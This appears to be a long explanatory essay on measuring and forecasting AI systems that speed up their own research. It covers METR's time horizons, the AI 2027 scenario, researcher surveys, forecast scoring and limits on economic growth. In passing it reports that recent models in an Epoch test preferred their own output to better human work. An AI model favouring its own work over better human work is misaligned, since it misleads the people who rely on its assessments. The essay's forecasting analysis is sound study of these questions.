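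Asking people how much time they save is no more reliable. In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) cites an earlier study in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) also found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report offered little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and it criticised Anthropic for counting one missing answer as a negative one.

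Randomised trials have become a less reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In these trials, researchers assign each task at random to be done with or without AI, then compare the times. METR's first trial found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers slower. In the follow-up, some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helps most and probably understated the benefit.

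Some direct evidence on research output comes from an internal Anthropic test, in which Claude Mythos Preview made a program 52 times as fast. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about four times as fast. However, the test had a clear goal, and a computer could measure success. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks AI increasingly handles the laborious part of research, but is unsure whether today's methods can produce good judgment about which problems to pursue.

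More research output does not speed up capabilities proportionally. Ho and Whitfill put labor's share of AI research at about a third, with compute making up the rest. If that is right, researchers who really are 12 times as productive would make progress only about 2.3 times as fast on the same compute. This is close to METR's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

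### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on AI models' performance on tasks rather than on code counts or surveys. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. One task in the set, speeding up a Python program with graphics chips, takes a specialist about eight hours, according to a review at emptysqua.re. A model with an eight-hour horizon might need only minutes to complete a task of that length, because the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

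METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, with an interval from 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, with a range from fivefold to elevenfold.

METR's time horizon has become a noisy measure because the best models now complete nearly all of its tasks. The estimate then depends on a few very long tasks, so one extra success or failure can change it by hours. It also depends on the fitting method. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then reduced it to 12 after correcting a mistake in its calculation. As of October 2026, METR listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The time horizon is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but it cannot show whether progress sped up again in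 2026.

### Weaker results on real work

Test tasks need clear instructions and a result that a computer can grade, and much real work has neither. METR reports in its *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular programming benchmark's automatic checks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data on the work that OpenAI's staff give to its models. The length of task the models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend would predict.

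In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

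OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of that index, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly models are improving at open-ended research.

METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which AI agents soon stalled while human contributors kept finding improvements, supports the same conclusion. An expenditure horizon measures this limit as the budget above which people achieve more than AI with the same money. AI with a low expenditure horizon cannot run the research alone, but it could still speed it up greatly, because researchers can leave the easy improvements to agents and work on the hard ones themselves.

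The NanoGPT contest is an imperfect stand-in for AI research. METR pointed out in an earlier note, which 4o4-ai summarises, that the public record omits failed attempts and that models may have seen the winning ideas in their training data. Seeing the ideas beforehand would make the agents look better than they are, so it cannot explain why they stalled. NanoGPT also has only 124 million parameters (weights), so methods that work on it may fail in a leading model.

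### Which claim each measure supports

| Measure | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores | Rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Anthropic's models are improving faster at well-specified tasks |
| METR's judgment of the cause | AI responsible for about 80% of the acceleration | AI was probably the main cause by October 2026, though outsiders cannot check this |
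| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 | OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply after a long stall |
| Kaplan's account of training | Most Claude models of 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations | Better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs |
| Anthropic's code | Over 80% from Claude; eight times as much per engineer | AI does most of the programming |
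| Staff polls | About 12 times as productive | Staff find the models extremely useful |
| Time horizon | Doubling about every 129 days | Progress has been faster since 2024 than before |
| NanoGPT and Epoch's own tasks | Agents stall early; no model meets Epoch's standard for employees | AI cannot yet replace researchers |

The evidence best supports a substantial but uncertain speed-up at one company, with people still choosing the direction of the research. OpenAI's record is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the company credits most of the change to other causes. A doubled pace also does not show that AI research has become self-sustaining. To establish that, researchers would need to know whether each new point of capability raises research productivity by the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that might have helped answer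 this.

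## How the date is forecast, and how forecasts have fared

People were forecasting dates for superhuman AI long before anyone could measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Forecasters extend a trend, model the remaining steps, ask experts or infer a date from market prices. Most forecasts give a median year, which readers often mistake for a prediction that the event will happen in that year.

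### What a median year means

The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% later or never. The running total passes 50% during 2030, so the median is 2030. But the most likely single year is 2028, and the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the event will not happen in 2030.

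*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His co-author Eli Lifland recalls in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time it came out in April 2025, the authors' medians were later than the story's dates, though most of them still thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, that will be only mild evidence against their forecasts.

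### Extending a trend

The historian Henry Adams tried this method more than a century ago. Fisher and Severini recount that Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to a law of acceleration for technology and then for thought, and concluded that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The coal figures were real, but nothing connected any particular amount of coal to a transformation of thought.

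Vinge and Ray Kurzweil instead extended trends in computer hardware, which at least bear on machine intelligence. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He uses "singularity" to mean a merger of human and machine intelligence, with the machine part vastly more powerful than all human minds together. His date for human-level AI falls within Vinge's range, and his date for the singularity is 15 years past the end of that range mainly because he is dating a different event.

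The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that an exponential is often just the early part of an S-curve. The usual equation for an S-curve is

growth rate = k × (1 − x/L)

where x is the quantity, L is its ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When x is 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as a pure exponential, so the data contain almost no sign of the ceiling. If x doubles every year at first, it gets from 1% of the ceiling to half of it in less than seven years, and by then its growth rate has halved. A forecaster who extends the early curve by 20 years will be badly wrong.

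Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but replies that a new one takes over each time, producing a "cascade of S-curves" whose overall path stays exponential. Recent AI gives this some support. OpenAI's pretraining almost stalled for about three years, but its models kept improving because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Still, Kurzweil's argument depends on a successor being ready each time, and past successions do not guarantee the next one. Modis does not say in his objection where the ceiling is, and an S-curve that levels off far above human ability would not delay superhuman AI.

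Forecasting a date from a trend also requires choosing the point at which the trend would produce superhuman AI. Even if Kurzweil is right about when a computer will match the brain's processing power, the software might come much later, as Vinge warned.

### From automated coding to superhuman AI

Milestone models try to supply the finishing line by breaking the route into stages. The AI Futures Project uses these:

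- *Automated Coder*: a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Superintelligence*: AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

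In the group's AI Futures Model, a feedback loop drives progress from one stage to the next. The model measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both speed up software research, which raises effective compute further. Once AI does all the coding, research taste largely determines how fast the remaining stages pass.

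The model behind the original scenario was simpler, and a computational physicist published a long critique of its code in 2025. One of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The modellers gave roughly a 40% chance to exponential growth and another 40% to a faster curve. On the faster curve, the horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled in four and a half months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

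That curve has a mathematical singularity. Its doubling times add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Today's measured ability, which ought to be the main evidence, therefore hardly affects the forecast date. A horizon of 15 minutes takes about 28 months to grow to a month of human work, and a horizon of 15 billionths of a second takes about 45 months. Making the starting ability 60 billion times worse delays the date by only about 16 months, compared with more than 13 years on the ordinary exponential curve.

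The physicist also complained that the code treated the 10% figure as certain, although it was among the most important numbers in the model. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published and accepted parts of it, but he still disagreed about method. He agreed to drop one argument for acceleration and released a version of the model that allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. The physicist was right about the curve. Recent acceleration is weak evidence for it, since many other curves also grow faster than an exponential. The group has since moved away from relying on it, and by August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the disagreement over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

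### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Model replaced the earlier model in December 2025. It forecast full coding automation about three years later than the earlier model had, mostly because it projected smaller gains from AI assistance before that point. The forecast dates have moved earlier since then.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
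| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the threshold for automated coding from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. That threshold is a judgment and can't be derived from a trend. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

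In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the forecasters guess would correspond to automated coding. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", or how many times faster software engineers work because of AI. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

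Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is late 2027. If current uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date is spring 2030.

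The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging because he had chosen his estimates before working out the results. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland added some delay for unknown problems, as he had with the 2025 model. That model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

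Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed his mind. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's estimates imply. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

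They reached these dates partly through simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the futures they had kept.

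That procedure draws its forecast from futures to which the model had given a very low probability, and the authors have not settled why the model was wrong. They also name METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts. If AI caused much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed, much of the reason for the revision disappears. The faster rise in capability would remain, and one of their extrapolations from it reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 even without further acceleration.

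Others have brought their dates forward too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction and many should have come months earlier, but worries that some now go too far. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose argument for a continuous takeoff shaped the earlier debate, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

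### Comparing AI 2027 with events

People can check a detailed scenario along the way, which they can't do with a bare date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers with events and found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's year of takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the group's estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%.

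The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average mainly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. The authors' estimate of uplift, AI's contribution to the pace of research, was only 17% of what they had predicted, and uplift matters most for an intelligence explosion. A commenter replied that AI companies' revenue, which is evidence that customers find the systems useful, had since exceeded the scenario's projection. In November, the authors judged that uplift was five months ahead of the scenario. Either uplift rose extremely fast within a year, or at least one of these estimates is poor. Both may be true, because researchers can measure uplift only roughly.

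Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. The scenario implied that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. In data from inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear or impossible requests.

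A hundredfold gap amounts to fewer than seven doublings. If real tasks lengthened as fast as METR's test tasks, doubling about every 129 days, they would reach the test tasks' current length in a little over two years. But Naam found slower growth between June and October, so the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a long-term rate, but they give a reason to expect full automation later than benchmark trends suggest. AI can still speed up research without doing long tasks alone.

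### Asking researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, which has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the 2023 survey. Taken together, the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would be able to outperform people at every task. They gave a 50% chance by 2116 that every occupation could become fully automatable.

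By AI Impacts' definitions, the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" should be close together. Both definitions require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and machines that can do every task can also do every job, since occupations consist of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. They may have thought of things a computer could do when asked about tasks, and of nurses and plumbers when asked about occupations.

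AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 50% date for AI to perform every task had moved to 2042, and the date for every occupation to 2098. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the date for every task at 2061. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

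A survey's forecast date also depends partly on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and that the analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgment, so the headline year may not be one a typical respondent would have chosen.

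Newer polls are small. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person, already existed. Another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The respondents therefore disagreed about whether AGI already existed and what it required, as well as when it would arrive.

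### Insiders and their incentives

Employees of AI companies can see unreleased models, so their forecasts may contain information that others lack. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Researchers in both groups thought AI would find it harder to come up with or recognise good ideas than to carry them out.

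The interviews also suggest why the two groups differ. One former employee said that company researchers had watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and sceptics noted that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too, and one participant said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the participants through their own contacts. Because the sample is small and far from random, the interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

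In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He relies mainly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research results using the original code, the best score rose from about 21% to 95% in 15 months. On a test of post-training small models, AI scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for versions made by human experts.

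Clark concedes that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. He argues that it may not need to, because most progress in AI research comes from enlarging a working system, finding what breaks and fixing it. When he wrote, AI had produced no other insight as striking as AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 Go match, which counted slightly against his view. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have largely removed that reason for doubt. His benchmarks are still open to the objection that AI does better on tests with clear scores than on ordinary research.

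Commercial incentives cannot explain every early date. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he had been predicting roughly that year for more than a decade. The evidence behind a forecast should be checked more closely when the forecaster has a commercial incentive, but the incentive does not make the forecast wrong.

### Reading the date from interest rates

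Investors lose money when they are wrong, so prices might reveal a more honest forecast. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. In either case lenders would demand a higher real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. A standard version of the relationship is

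r = ρ + m + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, r is 3%. Expected growth of 20% would raise it to 21%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 8%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real rates were too low for markets to expect either outcome soon.

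The argument is useful because it applies whether people expect the transition to go well or badly. But it concerns economic effects, and superhuman AI could exist for some time before most people's consumption changed. Workers who expect to lose their wages may also save more, which can push rates down. And the effect of a modest probability of an extreme outcome would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or inflation risk.

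Markets might be wrong, but those who think so can't easily correct them. They would have to borrow heavily and perhaps wait years for interest rates to rise, and their winnings might come when money mattered least. The same problem affects personal bets. When someone posted *AI 2027* on a discussion forum, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but noted that a bank loan might offer better terms. A long loan works as a bet on AI because a borrower who expects to be rich or dead soon expects to repay it easily or not at all.

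### The record so far

One-year forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions in a survey with the results at the end of that year. The forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of computer use, and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated AI's score by 20 percentage points.

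The errors have been larger over longer periods. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

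The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He says forecasters like him did not know in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so they often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

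Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. The 352 experts in the 2016 survey predicted dates for 32 specific milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall optimism "just right". An older analysis of a forecasting tournament from the foundation Open Philanthropy found that participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison were right to expect no large effects on output or employment by late 2026. People who predict test scores well may therefore not predict social change well.

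Company leaders' forecasting records look very different depending on how they are graded. Todd finds that the leaders were only a little too optimistic, with things they expected in six months usually taking six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions by prominent figures. The misses include a claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But the site deliberately selects the highest-profile predictions, and it counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss.

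### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored fairly only if it gives a fixed milestone, a date and a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a public prediction, but has to work out what "powerful AI" would mean before the prediction can be scored. It considers the prediction unlikely to come true and says it would have been better if Anthropic had named intermediate steps, so that people could check progress before the deadline.

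With those three things fixed, the Brier score is a simple way to reward both accuracy and honesty:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens by the deadline and 0 if not, and a lower score is better. If AI can build its successor without people by the end of 2028, Clark's 60% will score 0.16 and a sceptic's 20% will score 0.64. If it cannot, Clark will score 0.36 and the sceptic 0.04. Todd's 7% for the mathematics problem scores 0.86. One bad score proves little, since events with a 7% chance do happen, so researchers should average over many questions. Even then, most AI forecasts depend on the same pace of progress and tend to fail together, so 20 questions may provide far fewer than 20 independent tests.

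Forecasters should also record the conditions their forecasts depend on. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments impose a pause in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, its forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because that condition will not have been met.

Mechanism should be scored separately from timing, because a forecaster can get the date right for the wrong reason. For example, a forecaster might predict that self-accelerating research will produce superhuman AI in 2028. If it arrives that year because companies bought enormous numbers of chips while people still directed the research, the forecast should get full marks for timing but score poorly on mechanism. The forecaster's prediction of what comes next would then deserve less trust.

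| Forecast | Milestone and deadline | Stated chance | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine before 2000 | Above 50% | Wrong | AI helps to design better AI, but has not yet caused an explosion |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | None | Open | Several possible routes, so hard to mark wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | None | Open | Computing power grew, but better algorithms mattered greatly too |
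| Researchers surveyed in December 2024 | Major unsolved mathematics problem by about 2054 | 50% | Far too late | None given |
| Clark, 2026 | AI research without people by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | Open | AI already does much of the engineering; its ability to direct research is unproven |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 | "Likely" | Open | Evidence from one company that AI speeds up research |

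## Why faster AI progress need not transform the economy at once

Most forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were still right to expect little effect on output or jobs by late 2026. Test scores measure *capability*, meaning what the best AI systems can do. *Adoption* is how many people and firms use AI, and for how much of their work. *Output* is the value of everything the economy produces. The three can grow at very different rates. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in a year when only about a quarter of US businesses used AI and the US economy grew at close to its historical average.

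### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research can accelerate itself with only the capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. This acceleration would continue even if AI never learned to run a warehouse or calm a frightened patient, but economic output depends on broad capabilities like these. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the division is too simple, since coding skill, for example, is both narrow and broad.

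Faster progress in algorithms may not speed up AI's broad capabilities, because each improvement may add less to them. If algorithms improve twice as fast but each improvement helps broad capabilities only half as much as before, those capabilities improve at the old pace. This could happen if more compute is enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, while other practical skills depend on data that nobody has collected.

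Mathematics and software are likely to advance faster than other fields because a computer can check the results at once, whereas a manager may wait years to find out whether a reorganisation was a good idea. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues thought AI might soon solve old mathematical puzzles and find new materials while progress in messier fields stayed slow. The autumn's proofs are consistent with this, as is Epoch AI's finding that no model met the organisation's standard for employees on any of the organisation's own tasks. But a broad acceleration could look the same at first if AI masters easily checked work before the rest.

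### Weak links

Even AI with broad capabilities might raise output slowly. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work to make a product, and AI makes 80 of those hours instant but the other 20 are still needed. If all the workers can move to the remaining tasks, the firm can make at most five products in the time it used to take to make one, however good the AI becomes at its share. If AI is ten times as fast at its share instead, the work takes 28 hours and output rises 3.6-fold. And if AI frees accountants but the firm is short of electricians, output may not rise at all until someone trains more electricians.

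Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, despite the quality of its other parts, because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that the tasks machines cannot do could limit how much AI speeds up growth. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and those tasks take up more of the economy. Further progress on the cheap goods then adds less and less to total growth. They also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both the production of goods and the search for new ideas.

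Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet came into use.

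Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if AI could do some set of tasks without limit:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti mostly use σ = 0.3, which means that plenty of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. The table gives the factor by which output rises.

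| Tasks that AI can do without limit | Share of GDP | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Four-fifths of the economy | 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth. The formula holds everything else fixed, though, so it omits what former office workers would produce in other jobs. The result also depends heavily on σ. At σ = 1, an unlimited supply of any one task would make output infinite.

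Jones and Tonetti simulate future economic growth with a model in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

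The outcome therefore depends on the few tasks that are hardest to automate. If 5% of tasks, such as caring for a patient with dementia overnight, always required people, unlimited automation of the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

The simulations rely on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". ChatGPT's estimates imply that machines in US business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When Jones and Tonetti halved the estimated rate of automation, this minimum difference fell to 0.1 points.

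Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. Jones thinks that growth could explode, "but slowly", and that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, since damage to a single link can do great harm.

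### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looks for signs that an explosion in growth has begun. He defines an economic singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labor. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. If it is above 1, the economy increasingly consists of information capital producing more information capital, and growth has no upper limit.

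In one simulation, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years, even though the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Nordhaus therefore proposed six signs that would appear earlier. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes three of them among its 12 indicators. The table compares its July 2026 update with Nordhaus's results.

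| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | US data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous, with an elasticity near 1 | No timely, consistent estimates |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about 100 years from the threshold | Still rising on its long-term trend |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | The lab rejects this test because the ratio might eventually fall |
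| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than 100 years from the threshold | Rising; computing equipment is back to its share of the early 2000s |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | No regular data |

Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021, and newer data do not overturn its conclusion that the singularity is not near. Of the Stanford lab's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation, and two give strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were already rising before modern AI, and the lab counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Haver Analytics, using data up to early 2026, found that the fall in labor's share of income that many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

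Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that an economic explosion had not started, but his figure of 100 years until one might start deserves less confidence. He reached it by extending slow trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth takes off only once capital receives about 80% of income, and capital's share could rise much faster than it has in the past if AI suddenly became able to replace most workers.

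Official figures may also understate what AI has already done, because GDP mostly counts what people pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which Erik Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than companies earn from them.

### AI as a normal technology

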